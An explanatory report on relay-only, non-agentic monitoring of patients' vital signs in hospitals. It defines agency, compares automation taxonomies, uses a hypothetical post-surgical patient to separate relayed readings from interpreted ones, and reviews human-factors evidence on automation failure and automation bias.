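# Non-agentic AI monitoring in clinical settings: relaying vital signs without interpreting them

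## What a relay-only monitor does and does not do

Non-agentic AI monitoring in a hospital or clinic means using software to pass a patient's vital signs to staff without judging the readings or acting on them. Vital signs are routine measurements of basic body functions: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen), temperature and level of consciousness. Doctors and nurses use them to notice that a patient is getting worse and to check that a treatment is working. In this report, a relay-only monitor is a system that only delivers these readings, whereas most of the AI monitoring that researchers describe does more.

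### From the sensor to the nurse

A reading usually starts at a sensor. A clip on the finger shines light through the skin to estimate oxygen saturation and detect the pulse. Sticky electrodes on the chest detect the heart's electrical signal, and a cuff on the arm inflates at intervals to measure blood pressure. These sensors feed a bedside monitor, which has its own screen and computer. The monitor turns the signals into numbers and sounds an alarm when a number crosses a preset limit. This is the primary alarm, and it works even if the systems that receive the monitor's data are not running. Many patients on general wards have no such monitor. Instead, a nurse measures their vital signs every few hours and enters them in the record. A person nearly always assesses level of consciousness, by speaking to the patient and noting the response.

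A network can carry vital signs from the bedside to a central station (screens at the nurses' desk that cover many patients), to the electronic record, or to remote displays such as a phone or a control room in another building. Fortune (2024) described a control room at Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, where about 15 nurses and technicians sat in front of large screens covering hundreds of patients. The group was using the BioButton, a small sensor that sticks to the chest. Scientific American reports that UC Davis Health in California began using the same device in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 to track heart rate, temperature and breathing continuously.

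AI can be used at more than one point between the sensor and the nurse. In Houston, software marked a patient's name in red on the display when it found readings trending outside normal. Philips, which makes patient monitors, describes a scenario in which AI acts earlier. A finger probe slips and produces an artefact, a false reading caused by the measurement, and an AI agent analyses data from several devices and camera monitoring before the alarm reaches the nurse.

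A relay-only monitor sits between the device and the person, like the agent in that scenario, but does far less. It collects the numbers, transmits them, and displays them with the patient's identity and the time. If it contains any AI, the AI fetches and presents readings, as when a nurse asks a language model for the latest ones. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) includes nearly the same example under "deterministic task automation" in its taxonomy, where the system gathers vital signs from their sensors and turns on the display on request.

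### What "non-agentic" means

The word comes from AI safety research rather than from medicine. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They break agency into three properties, each of which comes in degrees:

- Affordances are the actions open to the system, and so its capacity to change things in the world.
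- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

They argue that humans could lose control of a very capable AI only if it had all three properties, so removing one should remove most of that risk. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, restricts two of them for redundancy.

That worry hardly applies to a hospital ward, but the list of properties is still useful there. A relay-only monitor has very few affordances. It can show numbers on a screen, but it has no write access (the technical ability to change a record, an order or a device setting). It has no preference about what happens to the patient, and it needs very little intelligence. Calling a patient monitor "non-agentic" therefore means that it does not choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and that it has neither the task nor the means to change the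 patient's care.

The term "non-agentic" also covers systems that interpret what they observe. Scientist AI is non-agentic by design, but its purpose is to generate causal theories that explain its observations and to assign probabilities to answers. Given a patient's readings, such a system could estimate the probability that a drug is suppressing the patient's breathing and still be non-agentic. So a hospital that asks only for a "non-agentic" monitor could get one that interprets vital signs.

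Bengio and colleagues treat a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) as having no goal when it only learns from what it observes, but as having a preference if its designers give one category twice the weight of another. On that reading, a developer who trains a deterioration alarm to count a missed emergency as worse than a false alarm has given it a small preference about the world. This may well be the right choice for an alarm. A relay-only monitor does not sort vital signs into categories, so its designers have no categories to weight.

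A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a formal argument that a predictor can forecast the results of actions without being an agent itself, but notes that someone could still build the predictor into an agentic system. Similarly, if someone connects a relay's output to a program that adjusts an infusion pump, the system as a whole is treating the patient, even though the relay has not changed. A specification therefore has to state both what the relay may do and which other software may read its output.

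"Non-agentic monitoring" does not appear to be an established clinical term, and it seems to have no standard definition in medicine. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025 and found no shared meaning for "agentic AI" in healthcare either. Technical developers associated the term with planning, memory and the use of software tools, while people closer to patients tended to mean a workflow automated in concrete steps. One interviewee, who runs a healthcare AI company, put passive listening and documentation tools at the low end of a spectrum and called their agency "one-directional", which would arguably make even a relay slightly agentic. Another would not call most current systems agentic, saying they are only good at one task. Twenty interviews are too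 few to show how common each usage is, but they do show that a buyer and a supplier could sign a contract for a "non-agentic" product and mean different things by it.

### Not interpreting and not acting

A relay-only monitor neither interprets vital signs nor acts on them. Interpreting means producing any output that indicates, even implicitly, what a reading means for the patient, including flags, rankings, scores and words such as "stable". Acting means changing the patient's care. A system can do either without the other, though people often conflate them.

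| | Does not act | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Interprets little or not at all** | Relay-only monitor: a screen displays "breathing rate 9 per minute, 04:00" | Fixed cut-off switch: an opioid pump stops when oxygen saturation falls below a preset number |
| **Interprets** | Risk score: a dashboard displays the estimated chance that a patient will deteriorate | Closed-loop control: an insulin pump predicts where blood glucose is heading and changes the dose |

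Risk scores are a familiar example of interpreting without acting. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* describes predictive models as producing probability estimates without initiating actions. *An Agentic Multimodal Sensing Architecture for CT-Guided Wearable and Respiratory Monitoring* presents OncoSense-Agent, a design for monitoring cancer patients that also fits this category, despite its name. Its intended output is a review-priority category with reliability scores and an explanation. It does not make diagnoses or change treatment.

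With the cut-off switch, a person did nearly all the interpreting in advance by choosing the number, and the machine only compares readings with it. Whether such a switch counts as agentic depends on whose definition is used. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* distinguishes agentic AI from rule-based automation that executes fixed logic, and the switch is plainly rule-based. But Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2026), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, place systems that carry out a care-relevant action within set rules, without immediate human confirmation, at the top level of their scale. They note that a simple rule-based system that starts an action may be more agentic than a sophisticated predictive platform whose output stops at a dashboard. A contract that only said "no AI agents" could therefore allow the pump switch.

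The same review contains the nearest published category to a relay-only monitor. Its scale has four levels:

- A0 is passive sensing, prediction or data relay without decision support.
- A1 systems analyse, alert or recommend, and humans keep authority over care.
- A2 systems propose, prepare or trigger an action that needs human authorisation or supervision.
- A3 systems act without immediate confirmation, within set rules.

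Of the 93 systems that Ragusa and colleagues coded, 4 were at A0, 67 at A1 and 22 at A2 or A3. A0 is still a poor fit for relay-only monitors. The scale measures how close a system comes to acting, so it groups a program that forwards a breathing rate with one that forecasts respiratory failure and recommends nothing. The 4 out of 93 is also weak evidence of how common relays are in hospitals, because the review looked for AI-enabled monitoring and assisted living and was unlikely to include a plain relay with no AI.

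Other scales also blur the line between relaying and interpreting. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, a non-profit institute that assesses health technology, grades the autonomy of AI in prescribing. Its example of the first level, "assistive AI", is a device that displays blood pressure trends for a clinician to review. A buyer who reads "assistive AI" on a product sheet may not know whether the product only displays data or also offers advice.

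Alerts are hard to classify because they change no treatment but prompt people to act. Ragusa and colleagues list alerting and escalation (calling for a person, or a more senior person, to attend) under "actuation" in their description of a system's parts, but a system that only alerts is at A1 on their scale, where humans keep authority. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes a hypothetical "monitoring agent" for a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The agent compares each clotting test with the target range, looks at the trend, and grades its alerts by urgency, and a human must consent before any dose changes. This agent interprets results and summons people, though it does not treat the patient. A strictly relay-only monitor does not interpret results or summon people.

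### The four stages of automation

A model from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, gives a finer division than the table. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set it out in 2000. They split the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. In health care, the corresponding machine would:

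1. alert staff to a patient's abnormal symptoms;
2. combine the symptoms into a diagnosis;
3. recommend a treatment;
4. deliver the treatment, as an automated infusion pump does.

Each stage can be more or less automatic, largely independently of the others. A machine might make the whole diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor, or the reverse. Researchers use the model to study, among other things, how well people cope when the automation fails.

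A relay-only monitor performs only part of the first stage, which also includes filtering. The health care example of this stage is an alert about abnormal symptoms. Identifying a symptom as abnormal requires a standard of what is normal, so the alert already involves interpretation, which a relay-only monitor does not do.

The first stage, acquiring information, can involve more than relaying values. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) applied the four-stage model to 94 studies of AI for medication reconciliation, which means checking a patient's medicine lists against each other for errors. In 92 of the studies, the AI only acquired information. In the other two it also analysed the information, but did not select a decision. "Acquisition" mostly meant using machine learning to extract drug names and doses from free-text notes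 or to identify pills from photographs. These programs can misread a note or mistake one pill for another. A supplier's statement that a product "only acquires information" therefore describes the product's job but does not guarantee that every value will come through as the sensor or the nurse recorded it.

### One patient, three sets of readings

A hypothetical patient illustrates the limits. The patient is on a hospital ward the night after surgery, with a patient-controlled opioid pump. The patient presses a button to get a small dose of a painkiller such as morphine, and the pump's settings limit how often it delivers one. The patient is not receiving added oxygen.

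| | 02:00 | 03:00 | 04:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Pulse (per minute) | 84 | 80 | 76 |
| Blood pressure (mmHg) | 124/76 | 118/72 | 114/70 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | Not recorded |

At 04:00 a relay-only monitor would put the following on the nurse's display, next to the patient's name and hospital number:

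> At 04:00, the breathing rate was 9 per minute, oxygen saturation was 91% on room air, the pulse was 76 per minute, blood pressure was 114/70 mmHg, and temperature was 36.8 °C. Consciousness was not recorded.

The display shows no red mark or downward arrow, and it does not use the words "low" or "stable". It also shows no early warning score, which adds up points for how far each vital sign is from normal. The patient stays in the same place on the ward list as an hour earlier. The entry for consciousness stays blank because nobody has assessed the patient since 03:00, and carrying "alert" forward from then would be a guess.

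Given the same numbers, a risk score would put an estimate beside the patient's name. A cut-off switch would have stopped the pump by 04:00 if set at 92% saturation, but would have let it run if set at 90%. The relay-only monitor does not page anyone and has no connection through which it could stop the pump, so the pump keeps responding to the button within its settings. If the patient is also on a bedside monitor and one of these values crosses a limit there, the primary alarm sounds as it would without the relay.

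## Telling relayed data from interpreted data

The 04:00 display is easy to classify because it contains only readings, their time and the patient's identity. Most products add something, such as a colour, a graph or a sorted list, and a reviewer has to decide whether each addition interprets the data. The four stages of automation are not enough to decide this, because the first stage, acquiring information, can cover more than relaying. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) applied the stages to judging and included even a computer's highlighting and prioritising in the first stage.

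### Three questions to ask of every output

A reviewer can put three questions to each output instead. They are a working procedure, not a published standard.

- Recovery: could a reader work back from the output to the exact reading?
- Norms: does the output depend on a view of what is normal or urgent?
- Agreement: would two competent clinicians, working separately from the same data, produce the same output?

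The norms question decides most cases. If the output depends on a view of what is normal, it is interpretation, even with the exact reading printed beside it. The agreement question helps identify judgements that nobody has written down. Two nurses who each summarise a night of readings in one sentence will probably mention different things, even if neither uses a word like "abnormal", and a program that writes such summaries has to make the same kind of choices. An output that fails only the recovery question has lost information, which is a fault in a relay, but showing the original reading as well fixes it.

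People can agree on an output even when it is interpreted data. Two nurses who use the same scoring chart should get the same total, but the total is still an interpretation because the chart's designers decided how many points each reading gets.

A quick way to check whether a system applies norms is to feed it a saturation of 97% instead of 91% and watch the screen. In a relay, only the digits or the height of a point on a graph will change. If a colour, a word or the patient's place on the list also changes, the software has compared the reading with some standard.

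### The 04:00 readings, one step at a time

"Oxygen saturation 91%, 04:00" passes all three questions. So does converting the temperature from 36.8 °C to 98.2 °F. A change of 0.1 °C equals a change of 0.18 °F, so when both scales are shown to one decimal place, each Celsius reading has its own Fahrenheit equivalent and a reader can convert it back. A display rounded to "98 °F" could mean anything from 36.4 to 36.9 °C.

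Rounding therefore fails the recovery question, although it requires no judgment about what is normal. It can still do real damage by hiding a change in a patient's readings. If a relay rounded breathing rates to the nearest 5, the 12 at 03:00 and the 9 at 04:00 would both appear as 10.

A trend line through saturations of 97%, 94% and 91% relays the data without interpreting it if it only joins the readings at their true times. The graph should also print the values so that readers can recover them. Extending the line to 05:00 interprets the data by predicting a reading. A straight line would reach 88%, but two clinicians might well expect something else, depending on whether they thought the patient was about to wake up or press the button again.

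Software can calculate the change since the last reading by subtraction and report that saturation is 3 points lower than at 03:00. Someone still has to choose which readings to compare, since the difference from 02:00 is 6 points. If the designer fixes that choice for every patient and shows both readings, the software doesn't need to make any judgment. Describing the change as "worse" instead of "three points lower" would add an interpretation.

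Showing a reading in red adds a judgement about the patient. The colour implies a cut-off number and a belief that crossing it matters, and sometimes an instruction too. NEWS2, the standard British early warning score, gives each vital sign up to 3 points. In the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a "red score" means 3 points for any single sign and calls for an urgent response on the ward. Red has other meanings elsewhere, and can have more than one on the same screen. *AmbuFlex*, an account of a Danish system for patient questionnaires, shows an epilepsy clinic's display on which red in the top row means a definite need to contact the patient, while a red bar lower down means that the patient reported a problem. A colour that only identifies the vital sign, such as blue for every saturation reading whatever its value, adds no judgement about the patient.

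The word "low" expresses the same comparison. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, defines codes such as "low" and "normal" in *ObservationInterpretationCodes* as a "rough qualitative interpretation" of a value. Its data format, FHIR, stores these codes separately from the number. DGHS's *Bangladesh Core FHIR Implementation Guide*, a national version of the format, has separate fields for the value, the interpretation and the reference range. A specification can therefore require the relay to read the value and ignore the interpretation.

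Whether 9 breaths per minute is "low" depends on which chart the nurse uses. In the Australian experiment *Detecting abnormal vital signs on six observation charts*, Horswill, Preece and colleagues (2010) counted 9 to 20 as normal. *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) gives a rate of 9 one point. An oxygen saturation of 93% was also normal in the experiment but usually scores 2 points in NEWS2.

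Sorting this patient to the top of the ward list changes no readings, but it implies that the nurse should see this patient first. Sorting by raw saturation, lowest first, needs no cut-off but still assumes that a lower number is more urgent. A patient with chronic lung disease whose saturation is always about 89% would appear above this one. Sorting by bed or alphabetically avoids ranking patients by urgency. If a nurse chooses to sort by saturation, the nurse has made that judgement.

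A score depends on judgements that its single number doesn't show. On the usual NEWS2 scale, the patient gets 1 point for breathing rate, 3 for saturation and none for pulse, blood pressure, temperature or breathing room air. The total is 4 if the patient is alert, but nobody has checked since 03:00. Confusion or difficulty rousing the patient would add 3 points, and a total of 7 calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical care skills. Displaying "4" therefore assumes that the patient is alert and that the usual saturation scale applies. NEWS2 has a second saturation scale for patients with a particular kind of respiratory failure, in which 91% scores nothing, so the same readings would total 1 if the patient is alert and 4 if not.

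"Deteriorating" depends on a definition the nurse cannot see. Romero-Brufau, Smunyahirun and colleagues (2025), in *Vital Signs—Only Machine Learning Model for Acute Inpatient Deterioration*, trained a model on records from Mayo Clinic hospitals in the United States to estimate the chance of deterioration within 24 hours. They defined deterioration as a call to the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. In the test records, 3,940 of the 4,011 events were team calls, so the word nearly always meant that staff had called for help. In training, they weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false alert, which Bengio and colleagues would call a preference. They also had to choose the probability that would trigger an alert.

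At the reported setting, the model caught 73% of events, and an event followed 30% of its alerts. An event followed 55% of alerts at the Rochester hospital but 9% in Florida, so the same alert would have been about six times as likely to be right in Rochester.

"Consider opioid toxicity" involves the most interpretation. Although "consider" softens the advice, the message still names a cause, relies on information that is not in the vital signs (the patient has an opioid pump), and suggests a treatment. Other explanations are possible, including a partly collapsed lung after surgery or a slipped finger probe, and competent clinicians could rank them differently.

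### Thresholds that a clinician sets

If the surgeon has asked staff to flag any saturation below 92%, a person has made the judgement in advance, as with the pump's cut-off switch. Software that turns the 04:00 reading red is still interpreting, because it applies the surgeon's judgement to a reading the surgeon has not seen. A nurse who knows about the threshold might also be reassured by a reading that stays black.

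Preset thresholds are meant to help staff interpret vital signs. *Optimising paediatric afferent component early warning systems*, a review of research on children in hospital, notes that wards often leave vital signs to junior staff who may lack the skill to interpret them. Thresholds "take knowledge to the bedside" and prompt staff to act, although the review found only weak evidence that these tools predict bad outcomes.

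The knowledge also varies from place to place. Horswill and colleagues had to change the cut-offs on one hospital chart before they could compare it fairly with the others, because more readings would have counted as normal under the original cut-offs. In a South African trial, *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards*, the score tested had a wider range of cut-offs than other published versions. Its chart led staff to record breathing rates for more patients, but not to respond better to abnormal readings.

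The relay could pass on the surgeon's judgement without applying it by showing the note beside the reading: "Surgeon's instruction, 22:00: call if saturation is below 92%." The nurse then makes the comparison and can see who gave the instruction and when. To remain a relay, the system has to show the note with every reading, including the 97% at 02:00.

### Readings that the display leaves out

Without the breathing rate, the 04:00 display would still be accurate, but it would give a nurse much less reason to suspect the opioid. The South African trial notes that some existing observation charts had no place for breathing rate, and that others had dropped oxygen saturation in its favour.

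The period a display covers matters as much as which vital signs it shows. A display of only the latest value shows 91% and no decline. A display of the last hour shows a fall from 94%, and one that starts at 02:00 shows a fall from 97%. The average of the three readings is 94%, which hides the fall. Sensors also average over shorter periods before any relay receives a number.

Showing everything is unrealistic. A sensor that produced one value per second would produce 86,400 a day, and extra information can hide what matters. Horswill and colleagues' new chart included only the vital signs its designers thought most important for detecting deterioration, with the most critical near the top, because they expected anything else to compete for attention. Choosing and ordering the vital signs this way was a clinical judgement, and probably a helpful one.

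A reviewer should therefore apply the three questions to the whole screen as well as to each number on it. The reviewer most needs to find out whether the values affect which readings appear. A rule such as "every reading on the hour" can be set before the patient arrives. "Only readings that have changed noticeably" requires the software to decide what is noticeable, and removes the steady readings that a nurse might find informative.

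### The scale of a graph

Two graphs can plot the same three points correctly and still give different impressions. The fall from 97% to 91% looks almost flat on an axis from 0 to 100%, where it takes up 6% of the graph's height, but looks like a collapse on an axis from 90 to 100%, where it takes up 60%.

Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, tested this effect with people they recruited online. In one experiment, participants saw bar charts and line charts whose vertical axis started at zero or above zero, and rated on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Starting the axis above zero made the same change look more severe in both kinds of chart. In further experiments, the effect persisted even when the chart had a clear visual sign that part of the axis was missing, so a warning label would probably not solve the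 problem. Nurses, who look at saturation graphs every day, may be harder to mislead, but the study did not test clinicians.

Starting every axis at zero can hide changes that matter. On a temperature axis from 0 to 45 °C, a rise from 36.8 to 39.1 °C would take up about 5% of the height. Correll and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates deceptive axes from truthful ones, and advise designers to consider what size of change is meaningful. Deciding that for vital signs requires clinical judgment.

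An axis that rescales itself to fit each patient's data is probably the worst arrangement, since a harmless drift from 98% to 97% could look as steep as this patient's fall. A specification can instead set one range per vital sign for all patients, name the clinicians who chose it, and require the numbers beside the points. It should also require readings to be spaced according to when they were taken, because plotting readings from 02:00, 03:00 and 03:10 at equal distances would give a false slope.

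### A reading that nobody took

"Consciousness was not recorded" passes all three questions because it reports the state of the record. HL7's *Breast Radiology Reporting*, a draft guide for a different field, includes FHIR's general definition of an observation as having either a value or a stated reason why the value is absent. A relay can therefore pass on a missing value like any other entry.

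A notice that no consciousness check has been recorded will draw the nurse's attention, and for a patient on an opioid pump it may be the most useful thing on the screen. That does not make it interpretation, since a respiratory rate of 9 shown without comment will also draw an experienced nurse's attention. The relay should report every gap in the same way, whatever the vital sign and whoever the patient. If it reported missing consciousness checks only for patients on opioids, it would be applying a view about who needs them. "Consciousness check overdue" is also interpretation, because someone has to decide how often a check is due.

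Filling a gap in the data is worse than drawing attention to it. Horswill and colleagues replaced missing values in their test data with the average of the readings before and after. That was reasonable in an experiment, but on a ward the same method would display a value that nobody measured.

### The objection that every display interprets

Almost any screen would fail the norms question if it were applied strictly enough, because someone chose the axis, the order of the vital signs and the size of the type, and had a reason for each. On this view, every relay interprets, and a supplier who claims otherwise has only hidden the judgement in the layout.

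The evidence for the objection is good. Horswill and colleagues plotted 48 sets of adjusted patient data, half of them with a single abnormal reading, on six paper charts, four existing ones and two versions of a new one. They asked 44 novices and 45 doctors and nurses to find any abnormality. All participants first memorised the same normal ranges and had to pass a test on them, but they still made 2.5 to 3.3 times as many errors with the existing charts as with the two new versions. The professionals made about as many errors as the novices. Two of the existing charts also used colour with the same cut-offs, so colour alone cannot explain the gap.

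The chart with the lowest design rating showed the key vital signs as bare numbers without colour coding, much as a relay-only monitor does. Novices made significantly more errors with it than with any of the coloured charts. Professionals did significantly worse with it than with the new chart, but not than with the older coloured ones. This is awkward for relay-only monitors, although readers had to search 13 sets of readings for one abnormal value, which is harder than reading a single current set. The charts also differed in many ways, and the team was testing a chart from its own project. Still, Chatterjee, Moon and colleagues had found a significant effect of chart design among five charts in a 250-bed hospital, so the evidence that design matters does not rest on one experiment.

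Even the raw record contains people's judgements. When Romero-Brufau and colleagues gave their model the time between measurements, its predictions improved significantly. They suggest that short gaps reflect a "worry factor", because nurses measure vital signs more often when they are concerned about a patient. A relay that shows accurate measurement times therefore passes on some information about the nurses' concern.

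The best reply is to concede that every display involves some interpretation, and to ask who made each judgement, when, and whether anyone can inspect it. A designer chose the graph's axis before the patient arrived, and its limits are printed on the graph. For the second NEWS2 oxygen saturation scale, the Royal College of Physicians wants a competent clinical decision maker to choose it, record the decision in the patient's notes, and cross out the unused scale on the chart. By contrast, a nurse who receives a "deteriorating" alert from a model with 37 inputs would struggle to work out which inputs caused it.

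A judgement that others can inspect can still be wrong. The College acknowledges that staff often put patients with chronic lung disease on the second scale without evidence that they need it. If someone had done this with the invented patient, the 04:00 score would be 1 instead of 4, assuming the patient was alert. But a colleague could find the mistake by reading the notes.

Testing only whether a monitor's rules can be inspected would also allow too much. NEWS2 would pass because its cut-offs are public, yet it plainly interprets readings. A chart's axis stays the same whether the patient's oxygen saturation is 97% or 91%, but the NEWS2 score changes because its designers considered 91% worse. A relay-only monitor can therefore include judgements about how to show everyone's readings, provided that the specification lists them, but not judgements about what a particular patient's reading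 means. This standard is looser than "no interpretation", but a reviewer can check it.

### A table for classifying outputs

The table applies the procedure to the 04:00 display. An output marked "conditional" can belong in a relay if the specification fixes the stated choice in advance for all patients. The FDA uses its own legal test to draw a similar line, so these verdicts do not settle whether a product counts as a medical device. A reviewer should also classify what the system displays and not only what its designers intended, particularly if a language model writes the text, since the model may add evaluative words.

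| Output | Can a reader recover the reading? | Does it depend on a view of normal or urgent? | Would two clinicians agree? | Whose judgement, or what to fix | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturation 91%, 04:00" | Yes | No | Yes | None | Relay |
| 36.8 °C as 98.2 °F | Yes | No | Yes | Number of decimal places | Relay |
| "Consciousness was not recorded" | Yes | No | Yes | Same wording for every gap | Relay |
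| Breathing rate to the nearest 5 | No | No | Yes | Show the original as well | Conditional |
| "3 points lower than at 03:00" | If both readings appear | No | Yes | Which earlier reading to use | Conditional |
| Line joining the readings | If the values appear | Only in the choice of axis | Once the axis is fixed | Designer's: axis, period and spacing in time | Conditional |
| Selected vital signs or hours | Not those left out | Only in the choice of what to show | Once the selection is fixed | Designer's: list the omissions and give access to the rest | Conditional |
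| Line extended to 05:00 | If the values appear | Not necessarily | No | Developer's: how the patient will change | Interpretation |
| Flag at the surgeon's threshold | If the value appears | Yes | Once they have the threshold | Surgeon's, before the reading | Interpretation |
| Red number, or "low" | If the value appears | Yes | Only with the same cut-off | Whoever set the cut-off | Interpretation |
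| Top of a list sorted by urgency | If the values appear | Yes | Not reliably | Whoever chose the sorting rule | Interpretation |
| NEWS2 total | No | Yes | With the same scale and complete data | Score's designers, and whoever chose the scale | Interpretation |
| "Deteriorating" | No | Yes | Not reliably | Developer's: definition, weighting and alert level | Interpretation |
| "Consider opioid toxicity" | No | Yes | Not reliably | Developer's: likely cause and next step | Interpretation, with advice |

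## Choosing how many steps from reading to treatment to automate

A monitor that scored the 04:00 readings, advised a change to the opioid pump, or stopped the pump would automate more of the steps between reading and treatment. The safety case for automating fewer steps is that each one left to a person is a chance to catch an earlier mistake. Suppose the patient's finger probe slips and the saturation reads 78%. With a relay-only monitor, a nurse can see the reading, go to the bed, find the patient awake and talking, and put the probe back. A risk score based on that reading gives the nurse a conclusion, perhaps without showing which reading produced it. A pump set to stop below 90% has already stopped, so the patient presses the button and gets no painkiller.

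The argument for automating more steps is that if the 04:00 readings are genuine, a machine can act on them without waiting for a busy nurse to look at a screen. The choice depends on how much automation helps when it works, how much harm it does when it fails, and how often it fails. Researchers have measured the help and the harm in experiments, though rarely in hospitals.

### Performance before and after automation fails

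Human-factors researchers expect more automation to improve performance while the automation works, but to worsen performance when it fails, because people have lost track of what is happening. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this idea by combining 18 experiments from several fields, including aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, did more of the work within a stage, or both.

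The experiments used different measures, such as the time taken to identify a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few had published effect sizes. The team therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, and again by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, for each experiment and averaged the results. Tau is 1 if performance always rises with automation, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if performance always falls.

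| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the current state of the system) | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −.242 |

The first three averages were statistically significant, and the one for workload fell just short of significance. "After the automation failed" means it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Tau compares ranks, so .509 does not mean that people performed 51% better, and −.337 does not show how bad the failures were. Some experiments did not match the averages. Of the 11 on situation awareness, four found no effect of automation and two found that awareness improved.

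The most relevant result for someone specifying a monitor comes from six experiments that compared automation that analysed information with automation that helped to select an action. The average tau was .68 while the automation worked and −.90 after it failed. The team concluded that automation is most likely to have drawbacks once it moves from analysing information to selecting actions, because people who choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. But the published figures for each experiment suggest that the −.90 appears to rest on only two of the six, both run by members of the same team.

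This boundary, between the second stage and the third, lies beyond the limit of a relay-only monitor, which stops within the first stage, acquiring information. A red number, a NEWS2 total and a risk score all come before the boundary. The finding therefore supports a ban on action, and on advice such as "stop the pump", better than it supports a ban on analysis. Analysis may still carry risk, since the team found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. Still, a hospital that bans all analysis probably gives up some routine performance to avoid drawbacks that these experiments suggest are smaller than those of automating decisions.

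### Whether the finding applies to experienced staff

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a failure, and it found no effect. Three measured situation awareness, and none found an effect on it.

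Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that real workplaces fit on a single scale of automation. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Several later dropped them, because pilots switch features such as the autopilot and the automatic throttle on and off independently. Devices on a hospital ward are also automated separately. The invented patient's pump already limits doses automatically, and a bedside monitor may sound an alarm, whatever the relay does. Limiting the relay therefore limits only one device, and the ward as a whole may be much more automated.

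The two researchers then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

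Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself fails. In the simulator, a valve failed to close while the software guiding the crew kept working. The equivalent on a ward would be a patient who deteriorates while the monitoring software works normally. More automation could well help in that situation.

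They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. They added that the test of situation awareness asked only which measurements were important, though an operator also needs to know their current values. However, the crews' own ratings of how far automation had taken them out of the loop did fit the prediction. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open for complex work.

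The criticism of the nuclear experiment is convincing, but the original evidence is still weak. Neither side had results from experienced nurses taking over after monitoring software failed.

A newer experiment supports part of the original finding, though it also used students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students do a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the two would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

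When the software missed a conflict, students whose software acted for them were not significantly less likely to resolve it, but those who did took 12.1 seconds longer. Students with the highlighting software raised more false alarms. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment cannot confirm the usual explanation for the delay.

The result also gives limited support to a relay, because the experiment compared flagging with acting. Highlighting aircraft by a rule is closer to showing a low saturation in red than to showing the bare number, and no group worked from a plain display while having occasional failures to correct. The experiment therefore gives a reason not to let software control the pump, but no reason to prefer plain numbers to flagged ones.

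### Automation bias when the software only analyses

Research on automation bias better supports a ban on analysis, because the bias can occur even when the software takes no action. People may follow wrong advice from the software or miss a problem because it didn't prompt them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category from the standard mammogram reporting scale and believed the suggestion came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5%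 for very experienced readers.

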